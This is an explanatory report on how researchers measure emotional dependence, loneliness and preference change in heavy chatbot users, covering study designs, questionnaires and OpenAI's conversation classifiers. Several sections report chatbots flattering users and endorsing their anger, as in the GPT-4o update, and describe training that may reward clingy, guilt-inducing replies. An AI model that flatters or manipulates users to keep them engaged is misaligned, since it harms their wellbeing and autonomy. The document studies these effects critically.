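# Measuring emotional dependence and preference change among heavy chatbot users over time

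## What would it mean for a chatbot to reshape its users?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of human writing to produce text. Many people use them for work and to look things up. Some also talk to them for company, which is the main purpose of apps such as Replika. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) describes people who confide in a chatbot, form romantic attachments to it and grieve when it changes or disappears.

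Since 2025, researchers have followed chatbot users for weeks or months to find out whether using chatbots changes them. Some measure loneliness, the feeling of lacking connection, which people can have even when they live with others. Others measure emotional dependence, which means feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed when separated from it. Another possible effect is preference change, a shift over time in what a person wants or chooses, such as whether she talks about a bad day with a friend or a chatbot. Much of the concern is about heavy users, the people who use chatbots the most, though each study uses its own cutoff. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) defined them as the 1,000 people who sent the most messages in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on a given day.

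Companies adjust their chatbots in response to what users do. Whether those adjustments help change the users is a harder question than how much the users change.

In January, an invented user named Ruth spends about ten minutes most evenings asking a chatbot for dinner ideas. In February she starts telling it about her day. By the end of March the chats last an hour and a half, and she has stopped phoning her sister on Sundays.

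One explanation is that the chats fill time that was already free. Ruth's sister had a baby in December and rarely answers her calls, so Ruth's evenings would have been empty with or without the chatbot.

The chatbot may also simply be useful to Ruth, who is retraining as a hygienist and has an exam in April. If she is using it to study, ninety minutes a night need not be more worrying than the same time spent with a textbook.

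Perhaps, though, the chatbot changed what Ruth wants. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that emotional support from AI is path-dependent, meaning that each step makes the next more likely. The chatbot is always available and its quality is steady, while human support is inconsistent. After two months of using it, Ruth may find a distracted sister with a crying baby poor company. On this account, preferences can begin to shift during routine use, without extreme attachment to a companion app.

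The remaining explanation adds that the company trained the chatbot on records of what kept people talking, and that this training favoured replies that changed people like Ruth, because changed people come back. Such replies might resemble the "uncalled-for engagement patterns" on a checklist in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable chatbot behaviour. The checklist covers leaving topics open ("We should talk about this next time"), making users feel guilty for being away ("I was waiting for you") and inviting them back without a task. The same phrases do not count if the user asked for a companion. Finding them in Ruth's transcript would not show where they came from, since a model could have learned "I was waiting for you" from novels.

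Ruth's usage log would look much the same under all of these explanations, and more than one may be true. For cases like hers, in which a user becomes distressed when the chatbot is unavailable, Fabes and colleagues leave open whether the accumulated exchanges built the reliance or mainly amplified a vulnerability the user already had.

### How user feedback gets into a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains and tests ChatGPT. Engineers take a model that has already learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and an update makes the higher-scoring kind of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether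 users like the answer. Once a version looks promising, the company runs an A/B test, giving it to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. The comparison covers thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

Developers can use a record of user behaviour as a score during training or as a reason to release one version of a chatbot over another. A record used in either way is an engagement signal. The deployment objective is whatever the developer trains or tunes the released chatbot to increase, such as approval ratings, return visits or task success. The two are easy to confuse, but they can differ. For example, a company may want users to succeed at their tasks but have little besides clicks to guide development.

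OpenAI used people's reactions both to train and to test an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. In training, it added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had by then become an important measure inside the company. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought it felt off. OpenAI released it anyway, then began withdrawing it within days because it flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

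That remedy sounds right, but long-term satisfaction is much harder to observe than return visits. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but does track how regularly people come back, because it believes a return visit shows that they found ChatGPT useful.

When users return to a chatbot, it may be because they find it useful, or because they feel uneasy without it. Suppose 1,000 people receive a certain style of reply and 350 return the next day, 300 because they have another task and 50 because they feel uneasy. Making the replies more accurate might raise the first group to 330, while making them clingier might instead raise the second to 80. Either change would bring the total to 380, so a training process that credits replies with later visits would reward both equally. It would give no credit to a reply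 that led a user to call her sister and so left her with no need to chat the next day. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem when it says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) uses the term "alignment myopia" for the general complaint that developers train on immediate preferences and give too little attention to longer-term consequences. *Position* (2026) adds a practical reason. Companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes and would struggle to turn them into the frequent, fine-grained scores that training needs.

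Meta has been unusually open about how directly it trains chatbots for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) states that the goal for Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger was to improve engagement "breadth" and "depth". Breadth is roughly the share of days in the test period on which a user engages at all, and depth is the total amount of engagement among those who engage. Nobody can train a model on these measures directly, so the team built models to stand in for them. The main one predicted which replies trained annotators would prefer. Others predicted user behaviour, such as whether the person would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and the team used that prediction to help select training examples.

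Return visits have proved harder to use. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), also at Meta, mention next-day return as a possible signal but trained on heart-emoji reactions instead, partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active eight to fourteen days later. They warn that very long-term signals such as retention are hard to predict from a single reply, and name retention as a target for future work.

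In Han and colleagues' experiment, models trained to earn hearts from users began to say goodbye more often, because people tend to leave a heart as they say goodbye. The models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. Training on an engagement signal therefore doesn't always make a chatbot clingier, and researchers have to find out case by case what a signal rewards.

Training rewards a change in the user only if two conditions hold. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) identifies them for a system that selects social-media posts: the posts must influence the user's opinions, and the altered opinions must then influence the system's reward. In Ruth's case, the replies must make her more attached, and her attachment must raise the later score that training credits to those replies. If either condition fails, any tendency of training to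 favour replies that change her must have another cause. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this argument. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) calls the resulting behaviour "social reward hacking", the use of social cues to shape a user's preferences and so earn short-term rewards such as longer conversations. This can happen without anyone intending it.

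### Three claims that need separate evidence

Showing that users changed requires comparing them over time. For example, researchers could give a user the same loneliness questionnaire in January and in March and check whether the score changed.

To claim that the chatbot caused the change, researchers would need to compare Ruth in March with Ruth as she would have been in March without the chatbot. Nobody can observe the second Ruth, so researchers compare groups instead. The change in Ruth's score over time can differ from the chatbot's effect in either direction. She may grow lonelier for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Or her score may stay flat when, without the chatbot, she would have joined a choir and felt less lonely. In that case, the chatbot had an effect even though her score didn't change.

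Testing the claim that **the objective caused the chatbot to do it** requires a third comparison, between people who use a chatbot tuned towards one objective and people who use an otherwise identical chatbot tuned towards another. Comparing chatbot users with non-users is not enough, because a chatbot that is available at two in the morning and never loses patience might make people dependent even if its developer had never considered whether they came back. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* distinguishes the technology's built-in advantages from a business model that amplifies them.

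The GPT-4o episode illustrates the distinction. OpenAI believes that its changes to the reward signals probably made the chatbot more flattering. That is evidence about how an objective affects a chatbot, but the company's account includes no measurement of whether two or three days of flattery left anyone lonelier or more dependent.

### What each kind of study can establish

The cheapest design is a **one-off survey**. A researcher asks a thousand users, once, how much they chat and how lonely they are. This can show how common something is and whether two things are correlated. If heavier users turn out to be lonelier, chatting may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have turned to chatting (reverse causation). Some other factor may also drive both (confounding). For example, working night shifts can leave a person with few friends and awake at hours when only a chatbot will answer.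 Confounding can affect usage logs too. Han and colleagues found that users who tapped more hearts were more likely to stay on, after adjusting for factors such as how many prompts a person sent on the first day. But cheerful people may both tap more hearts and stick with more apps, in which case getting everyone to tap more hearts would not make anyone stay longer.

A **panel study** surveys the same people several times without assigning them to experimental groups. It can show that people changed and the order in which the changes happened. If heavy chatting in January predicts a rise in loneliness by March among people who started out equally lonely, it becomes less plausible that loneliness simply caused the chatting. Confounding is still possible because participants choose how much to chat. A break-up in February could raise both chatting and loneliness by March.

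Panel studies also lose participants over time, and this attrition can create a false appearance of change. Suppose half of 100 participants score 2 on a loneliness scale and half score 4, for an average of 3. If 30 of the lonelier half stop answering, the average among the rest falls to about 2.6, though nobody has become less lonely.

A **randomized trial** deals with confounding by assigning people at random to use a chatbot or not, or to use different versions of one, instead of letting them choose. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them is good evidence of cause. Attrition can still undermine the comparison if different kinds of people drop out of each group.

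Random assignment supports causal claims only about what the researchers assigned. In the four-week trial run by the MIT Media Lab with OpenAI, for example, the researchers assigned voice or text and the type of conversation. Extended daily use was the participants' choice, and OpenAI cautions that its links to their wellbeing are not causal findings.

Fabes and colleagues point out that a single ten-minute session can answer questions about first encounters, but not about how a relationship with a chatbot develops. In longer trials, however, a chatbot with memory adapts to each person, so two participants assigned to the same chatbot may be using rather different ones after several hundred exchanges.

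Company A/B tests are randomized trials too, and some come close to the comparison needed to test the claim about objectives. Han and colleagues randomly gave users one of three models that differed only in how much weight training had put on hearts, but they measured how many hearts people left. Nie and colleagues ran their tests for seven days and judged success by engagement breadth and depth. Neither outcome would show changes in a user's life outside the chat, such as whether Ruth had stopped phoning her sister.

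In a **deactivation experiment**, the researcher recruits existing users and randomly assigns some of them to stop for a set period. This reaches people with established habits, whom a trial of newcomers would miss. If a student feels worse during two weeks without the chatbot, she may be dependent on it, or she may just miss its help with her exams. A two-week break also may not reverse the effects of having started, because some may last longer. The most attached users may refuse to take part or secretly switch to another chatbot.

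Whatever its design, a study should report the size of a change as well as its direction. Different studies use different questionnaires, so researchers often report a standardized effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the chatbot group ends up 2 points lonelier than the comparison group, the effect is 0.2. This kind of average can hide large changes in a few users. If 5 users in every 100 become 20 points lonelier and the other 95 do not change, the group average rises by one point, an effect of about 0.1, the same as if all 100 had become one point lonelier.

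## How are emotional dependence, problematic use and changed preferences measured?

Most studies of chatbot users rely on questionnaires. Participants rate a list of statements, researchers average the ratings, and a higher average counts as more loneliness or dependence. The meaning of a rise in a participant's average depends on the statements.

### The questionnaires in the OpenAI–MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI and reproduces every item on its four main questionnaires. The 981 people who finished the trial answered them repeatedly.

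The researchers measured **loneliness** with the eight-item UCLA Loneliness Scale (ULS-8), which Hays and DiMatteo published in 1987 as a short form of a longer questionnaire. Respondents rate each statement as never, rarely, sometimes or often true of them, scored from 1 to 4. Six statements describe problems, such as feeling left out, lacking company or having nobody to turn to. The other two describe being outgoing and being able to find company when wanted, so researchers reverse those scores before averaging all eight.

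They measured **social contact** with the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale (LSNS-6), a short version that Lubben and colleagues tested in 2006 on older people living at home in Europe. Respondents count how many relatives they have seen or heard from in the past week, how many they could talk to about private matters and how many they could call on for help. They then do the same for friends. Each answer scores from 0 points for "none" to 5 for "nine or more".

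Fang and colleagues call the resulting average "socialization", but four of the six items count close relationships rather than recent contact. If Ruth stopped seeing her friends for a month but still believed she could call on them, those four answers would not change. The scale also groups numbers into bands, so going from eight friends to five doesn't change an item's score, while going from two to one lowers it by one point.

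To measure **emotional dependence**, the researchers took five items from the "craving" part of Sirvent-Ruiz and colleagues' 2022 scale of dependence on other people and reworded them to refer to a chatbot. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The statements cover feeling unbearably empty when the chatbot becomes distant, being unable to bear losing access to it, needing it more than other people need theirs, always needing it to be available, and thinking of oneself as emotionally dependent on it.

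For **problematic use**, meaning compulsive or excessive use that harms other parts of life, they used the eleven-item Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which Yu, Chen and Yang published in 2024. It has the same 1-to-5 range. The scale was written for ChatGPT, but its content closely resembles the criteria for Internet gaming disorder in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. Both cover constant thoughts about the activity, irritability without it, spending more and more time on it, failed attempts to cut down, lost interest in other things, continuing despite problems, lying about how much one uses it, and using it to escape bad feelings.

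The DSM-5 requires at least five of nine criteria within twelve months, while the trial averaged responses to eleven statements and set no threshold. Someone who fully agrees with five statements and fully disagrees with the other six scores about 2.8. Someone who answers 3 to every statement scores higher, though the first person sounds more like someone with a serious problem.

Fang and colleagues measured loneliness and social contact before the trial began, but first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting. Any dependence that developed in that week is therefore part of the starting score.

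### What a change of 0.1 or 0.5 points amounts to

Suppose Ruth fills in the loneliness scale in January. She answers "rarely" to the six items about problems and "sometimes" to the two about being outgoing and finding company. Once those two are reverse-scored, every answer is worth 2 points, so her total is 16 and her average is 2.

In March, she feels left out "sometimes" instead of "rarely" and answers everything else as before. Her total is now 17 and her average is 2.125. One person's average cannot rise by less than 0.125, so a rise of 0.1 must be an average across a group. For example, the group average would rise by 0.1 if four in every five people moved up one step on one item and the fifth did not change.

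For her average to rise by 0.5, to 2.5, Ruth's answers would have to move four steps in total. She might also lack company more often, feel isolated more often and find company less often when she wants it. A friend who saw both sets of answers would probably notice the difference.

Half a point is larger on some scales than on others. The table uses the averages and standard deviations from Fang and colleagues' first measurement on each scale.

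| Questionnaire | Items and range | Effect of one step on one item | First average (standard deviation) | 0.1 points in standard deviations | 0.5 points in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 8 items, 1–4 | 0.13 | 2.22 (0.77) | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Social contact | 6 items, 0–5 | 0.17 | 3.23 (0.92) | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Emotional dependence | 5 items, 1–5 | 0.20 | 1.45 (0.73) | 0.14 | 0.68 |
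| Problematic use | 11 items, 1–5 | 0.09 | 1.20 (0.35) | 0.29 | 1.43 |

A half-point change in problematic use is very large for this group, because almost everyone started near the bottom of the scale. A person would average about 1.20 by disagreeing completely with nine statements and slightly less firmly with the other two. Scores that low can hardly fall, so a trial with participants like these could detect harm much more easily than improvement.

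People who start with extreme scores also tend to score closer to the average the next time, because extreme scores are partly due to chance. If Ruth first fills in the loneliness scale on her worst evening of the winter, she will probably score lower on it in March whatever she does in between. Researchers who select the most dependent users and follow them therefore need a comparison group, even if they only want to know whether those users got better.

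### The companion-user survey

*Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 adults who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. It measured problematic use with an adapted version of Scott Caplan's 2010 Generalized Problematic Internet Use Scale 2 (GPIUS2). The original covers preferring to socialise online, going online to feel better, preoccupation with the internet, trouble controlling one's use, and the resulting damage to the rest of one's life.

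Longer chatbot sessions were associated with slightly more loneliness. The correlation was 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. How often people used the chatbot was not significantly correlated with loneliness. A larger statistical model, which included neuroticism, social network size and problematic use, explained about half of the variation in loneliness. In that model, session length did not predict loneliness directly, but longer sessions were associated with more problematic use, which in turn was associated with more loneliness.

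*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on chatbot relationships, suggests from this that intense use may lead to problematic behaviour that worsens loneliness. A one-off survey is weak evidence for that, since the loneliness may have come first. The questionnaire also gives people higher scores for socialising online or seeking comfort there, so lonely people will tend to score higher regardless of how the technology has affected them.

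The survey also asked companion users why they started. Curiosity about the technology was the most common reason, at about 31%, while about 12% cited companionship, so most users may not be looking for a companion. The researchers sorted users into seven profiles and concluded that similar patterns of use can be associated with greater social confidence in some people and a risk of isolation in others.

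### Do scales for people and the internet fit chatbots?

Researchers usually defend a questionnaire by citing its reliability. Liu and colleagues give a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84 for the ULS-8 and 0.91 for the original GPIUS2. Alpha is high when people who score high on one item also tend to score high on the others, which can happen even if the items measure the wrong thing. The figure also may not hold when researchers replace "internet" with "chatbot" or drop items to save time, as Liu and colleagues did with some of their scales.

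The item about feeling empty when the chatbot becomes distant describes something a partner can do, by growing cold or no longer calling. The nearest equivalents for a chatbot might be a refusal, a lost memory of earlier chats or a change of tone after an update. A user who has experienced none of these has to guess what the item means.

The item about always needing the chatbot to be available has the opposite problem, because too many people can agree with it. Suppose Ruth gives it a 2 in January and a 4 in March, when she is studying for an exam every night, and disagrees completely with the other four dependence items both times. Her dependence score rises from 1.2 to 1.6, more than half a standard deviation, though her feelings about the chatbot have not changed. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) raises this concern about the field's home-made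 scales, whose questions about craving, withdrawal and tolerance may mix up emotional dependence with reliance on a useful tool.

A subtler weakness of the loneliness scale is that respondents may come to interpret its items differently. In January, Ruth takes "I can find companionship when I want it" to be about people. By March, she may count the chatbot. She would then score as less lonely without spending any more time with people. That score may be right, since loneliness is a feeling and she may feel less of it. But a researcher studying whether chatbots bring people closer to other people could easily misread the change as evidence that they do. Even the Lubben scale could have this problem, because its instructions tell respondents to include online friends, and some may count a chatbot as one.

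Studies define these terms in overlapping ways. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026), a review of research on problematic AI use, describes one study that defines AI addiction as excessive attachment to AI systems together with difficulty stopping. If attachment is part of the definition of addiction, we learn very little from a finding that attached users are more addicted. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) complains that researchers spread their work across labels such as trust, reliance, attachment and dependence, though these refer to different processes. Yan rated 16 of the review's 22 original empirical studies as lower-leverage evidence and six as moderate. One person made all the ratings, so others might rate the studies differently.

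Some newer scales try to measure separately what the adapted scales combine. LLM-D12 measures dependence on a chatbot for tasks separately from dependence on it as a relationship, which would help with Ruth's exam. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026) describes the 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 people. The scale distinguishes feeling close to an AI from using it in place of human contact and from believing that it deserves moral consideration. The items on replacing human contact come closer to measuring preference change than anything in the OpenAI–MIT trial's four main questionnaires. To show that the scale detects change, researchers would still have to give it to the same people over time and compare their answers with their behavior.

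### Logs, transcripts and choices

**Usage logs** don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty but, like Ruth's, they don't record why people use the chatbot. Heavier use is not always a worse sign. Fang and colleagues cite research on video games in which heavily involved players fared better than lonely players who played casually.

Logs can also be less exact than they look. Fang and colleagues estimated time spent from the messages exchanged, using rules of thumb for text chats. Their participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day after being told to chat for at least five, so most of that figure probably reflects the instructions. A company's log of Ruth's evening chats would also miss any time she spent with a competitor's chatbot.

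**Automated classifiers** are programs that label what people write. OpenAI, for example, has used language models to look for signs of loneliness or dependence in ChatGPT conversations. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) show how much the results depend on what the labels mean and what researchers count. They studied chats donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Five annotators looked for 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, and labelled signs of harm separately. The researchers define emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes, for example, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy.

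At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the 114 companion chats, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. How common these warning signs seem therefore depends on whether conversations or messages are counted. Signs of harm appeared in 10.5% of conversations.

Language models then reproduced the annotators' labels satisfactorily for 12 of the 14 behaviours in at least one set-up. The researchers caution that some behaviours came from only a few users, so the models may do worse on new people. Even a perfect classifier could use only what users type, so it would miss that a user had stopped phoning her sister if she never mentioned it. A user who writes that she would die without the chatbot may also just be exaggerating how much she likes a recipe it gave her.

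Nguyen and colleagues left out 41 transcripts that were entirely role-play, because lines a user writes for a character may not express the user's own feelings. Their data are also of little use for measuring change over time, because half of the participants whose chats had usable timestamps had histories of no more than a few hours.

**Stated choices** come closest to measuring preferences directly. Liu and colleagues asked companion users whether they would rather talk to a chatbot or a person in various situations, and why. Some studies have asked the same people more than once whether they would rather confide in an AI or a human, to see whether their answers change.

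People's answers may change even when their preferences haven't. In January, Ruth might choose to tell her sister about a bad day, and in March she might choose the chatbot. If she imagines her sister as she is now, half-listening while a baby cries, the alternative has got worse, and Ruth may want exactly what she wanted before. A researcher could reduce this problem by describing the alternative in full each time, for example as a close friend who is free for the next half hour. People may also give the answer that sounds healthier, and saying they would call a friend takes much less effort than calling one.

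**Behavioural tests** give people something real to do, which can reveal habits they have not noticed or would not report. For example, researchers can see whether participants take an opportunity to say goodbye to a chatbot when a study ends, or compare how much they enjoy a chat with how strongly they want another. But the same action can have different motives, since someone may say goodbye out of affection or politeness. People may also choose differently in a paid study, with a chatbot the researchers picked, than they would at home.

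These measures are most useful together. If Ruth's dependence score, her stated choices and her phone calls to her sister all moved in the same direction, one badly worded question would be a much less likely explanation.

### The dispute over "addiction"

Problematic-use scales borrow heavily from research on addiction, and researchers disagree about whether chatbot addiction exists. Shen, Huang and colleagues argue that it does in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026). They searched Reddit for posts about being addicted to, hooked on or obsessed with chatbots. After narrowing their criterion to people describing their own addictive use, they kept 334 of 794 posts and comments.

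They compared these accounts with six components of behavioural addiction proposed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned symptoms. Of these, 55% described the chatbot dominating the user's thoughts or behaviour, 32% described conflict with other parts of life, 23% described failing to cut down, 19% described feeling bad when unable to use it, and 14% described using it to change their mood. One user kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and reported chest pain when doing anything else. The sixth component, tolerance, is the need for more of an activity to get the same effect, and it does not appear among the symptoms the team coded.

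Shen and colleagues attribute the appeal to the "AI Genie" phenomenon, their term for users being able to get exactly what they want with almost no effort. Among the people they could classify, 125 were absorbed in role-play, 86 were attached to a chatbot as a companion and 13 could not stop asking questions. Because role-play was the largest group, transcript studies that exclude it may miss many of the people who worry most about their use. Nguyen and colleagues' study excluded it, though for good reasons.

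The study is convincing evidence that some people experience their chatbot use as an addiction and believe it has damaged their lives. It cannot show how common such people are, because the researchers searched for posts about addiction. The match with the addiction literature is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the coders took many of their symptom categories from that literature. No clinician examined the users, and people who post about being addicted may have learned how to describe it from other posts.

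*Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), UBC's announcement of the research, suggests that chatbot design could be partly to blame. The evidence is that Reddit users mentioned features such as constant agreement, which came up in 13 of the companion cases. They may well be right about what hooked them, but they cannot see what a company trained its chatbot to do.

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, had already questioned whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a useful concept. Shen and colleagues summarise the objection as a lack of evidence that users suffer negative consequences or become less able to function. They respond with users' accounts from Reddit, but agree that researchers should avoid treating everyday behaviour as a disorder.

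Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports a similarly sceptical conclusion from a later critical review of 12 studies in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers accept that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but conclude that the studies establish neither true psychological attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. They also conclude that people's involvement varies along a wide spectrum.

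Some researchers dispute the sceptics' conclusion about attachment. In attachment theory, an attachment figure is someone a person turns to for safety and misses when they are apart, which goes beyond feeling close. According to Harvard, its researcher Julian De Freitas sees AI companions as "hyper attachment objects" because they respond personally, at any hour and with little risk of rejection. In one study, Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member, but a closeness rating does not show that they rely on Replika for safety. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* also covers a more relevant survey of 123 Replika users, in which those who thought better of the relationship reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal. However, the researchers recruited them from social media groups for fans of companion chatbots.

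The Reddit study and the sceptical review can be reconciled, because some users can have severe problems even if researchers have not shown that those problems form a separate disorder. The problems might instead be a new form of an existing difficulty. In 22 of the role-play cases, people described maladaptive daydreaming, which means fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life, and some had struggled with it before they found a chatbot. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating intense chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, but their viewpoint article only sets out a framework for others to test.

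Such a test could draw on the World Health Organization's criteria for gaming disorder, which require impaired control, a growing priority over other activities and continued use despite harm, typically over twelve months. A four-week trial is too short to show this, and a high score for needing the chatbot does not establish any of the three. If Ruth tried to stop chatting at eleven but was still typing at one, night after night, and then failed her exam, that would be much stronger evidence of a problem than her agreeing, on a scale from 1 to 5, that she always needs the chatbot to be available.

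## How common is emotional dependence among heavy users?

Questionnaires reach a few thousand people at a time, while chatbot companies can analyse millions of conversations. The companies can count heavy users and conversations in which people sound lonely or attached. These figures come close to showing how common emotional dependence is among heavy users, but they don't give the actual share, because the logs don't contain users' dependence scores.

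Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had not studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until late 2024. One of the researchers who then studied it described the work to them as "going into the darkness".

### How OpenAI labelled three million conversations

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to analyse over three million conversations without anyone reading them. They wrote 25 classifiers, each consisting of a question and instructions for the model. One question was whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name like "honey" or "sweetie".

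Five broad classifiers check the whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and potential dependence. If the model detected one of these, it then applied the narrower classifiers linked to it. Twelve of the narrower classifiers cover the user's messages, for example whether the user is distressed when the chatbot is unavailable or finds it easier to talk to than friends. Six cover the chatbot's messages, such as whether it claims to be sentient. The last two cover exchanges between them, such as agreeing to be someone's girlfriend. Running the broad classifiers first saved a lot of computing, because most conversations had little emotional content, but the narrow classifiers could not catch anything the broad ones had missed.

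A single "yes" from a classifier is weak evidence of emotional dependence. The classifier for affectionate language, for instance, counts "Thank you for being here", which some people would write to anyone who helped them. The researchers checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples. They treat the results as descriptive statistics because the model will sometimes mislabel a conversation.

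Long conversations also offer more chances for a false alarm. When the model judges messages one at a time, a single mistaken "yes" is enough to flag the whole conversation. The researchers tried to correct for this by scoring each conversation by the probability that a random draw of K of its messages would include a flagged one. If m of the N messages are flagged, the corrected score is 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. When K is 10, a conversation with 40 messages, one of them flagged, scores 0.25 instead of 1. On conversations from the accompanying randomized trial, the correction lowered the heaviest users' scores somewhat but left the overall pattern in place. For the platform data, the model judged each conversation as a whole, which keeps errors on individual messages from adding up, though a long conversation still contains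 more text that the model could misread.

### How concentrated emotional use was

The researchers looked for heavy users in Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to draw out more emotion than typing. In a preliminary sample of almost 400,000 conversations, most classifiers flagged 3 to 10 times as many cases in voice chats as in text chats. In the trial, researchers assigned people to voice or text and found no clear sign of this difference, so people who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice.

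Anyone who ranked among the 1,000 most active voice users on even one day joined the heavy-user group and stayed in it. The researchers also drew a random sample of other voice users for comparison. After they removed people who often chatted in languages other than English, about 6,000 heavy users were left.

These heavy users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group, and a few, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often. Yet most heavy users triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The only users who triggered a classifier often were in the top tenth, and a few of them did so in more than half of their conversations.

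The researchers ranked people separately for each classifier, so the tenth who heard the most pet names may not be the tenth who most often sought comfort. Someone can also regularly seek comfort from a chatbot without needing it. The rankings therefore don't show that a tenth of heavy users are dependent.

The researchers also surveyed both groups in November 2024 and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group agreed with either statement. They also expected to be slightly more upset if ChatGPT's voice or personality changed. These small differences suggest that how much people use ChatGPT doesn't reliably indicate how attached they are to it. However, people chose whether to respond, and the survey appeared only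 on ChatGPT's website. It therefore missed people who talked to ChatGPT on their phones, where Advanced Voice Mode was at first exclusively available, and never opened the website.

About 400 people both answered the survey and had enough English conversations to analyse. Conversations from those who called ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect something users recognise in themselves.

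The last survey question asked whether using ChatGPT had increased or decreased people's desire to interact with others. This is nearly a question about preference change, but it relies on people knowing what changed them. If Ruth answered "decreased", the actual cause might be her sister's new baby.

### What changed within the same users

Phang and colleagues followed the heavy users over three months. For each person and each classifier, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that triggered the classifier, then fitted a straight line through the daily shares. If the share of Ruth's conversations in which she sought comfort rose steadily from 10% on the first day to 40% sixty days later, her line would have a slope of half a percentage point a day. They fitted lines only for people with at least 14 days of use, roughly the more active half of the group.

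Most users' trend lines were flat or sloped downwards, while a small group's rose. This counts against the idea that heavy users generally become more emotional with a chatbot over time, but the method could miss some of the change. Users entered the group on an unusually busy day, so their later days were likely to be more ordinary. Anyone who was already attached by then would show a flat line at a high level. The classifiers also covered only voice conversations, so a user who switched to typing about their troubles would seem to be growing less emotional.

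The rising lines also need careful interpretation, because some would rise by chance, especially for people with only a couple of weeks of data. The share of conversations that are emotional can also go up while their number stays the same. If Ruth has two emotional conversations every day but stops asking about dinner, and so goes from ten conversations a day to four, her share rises from 20% to 50%.

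When someone became more emotional with ChatGPT, the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in the person's life caused the change.

### OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI later estimated that about 0.15% of all active ChatGPT users, heavy and light, and 0.03% of messages in a given week show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". The guide behind the estimate separates healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Someone who chats every night but also sees plenty of friends should not count. The estimate covers only potential attachment, since nobody checked with the users.

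*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, and 0.15% of that is over 1.2 million people.

OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million people covers a single week. The total for a year would also be 1.2 million if the same people showed these signs every week, but about 62 million if they were different people each week. OpenAI doesn't report how long the signs last, so its estimate is consistent with either a small group with a lasting problem or a much larger group who each showed the signs for only a week.

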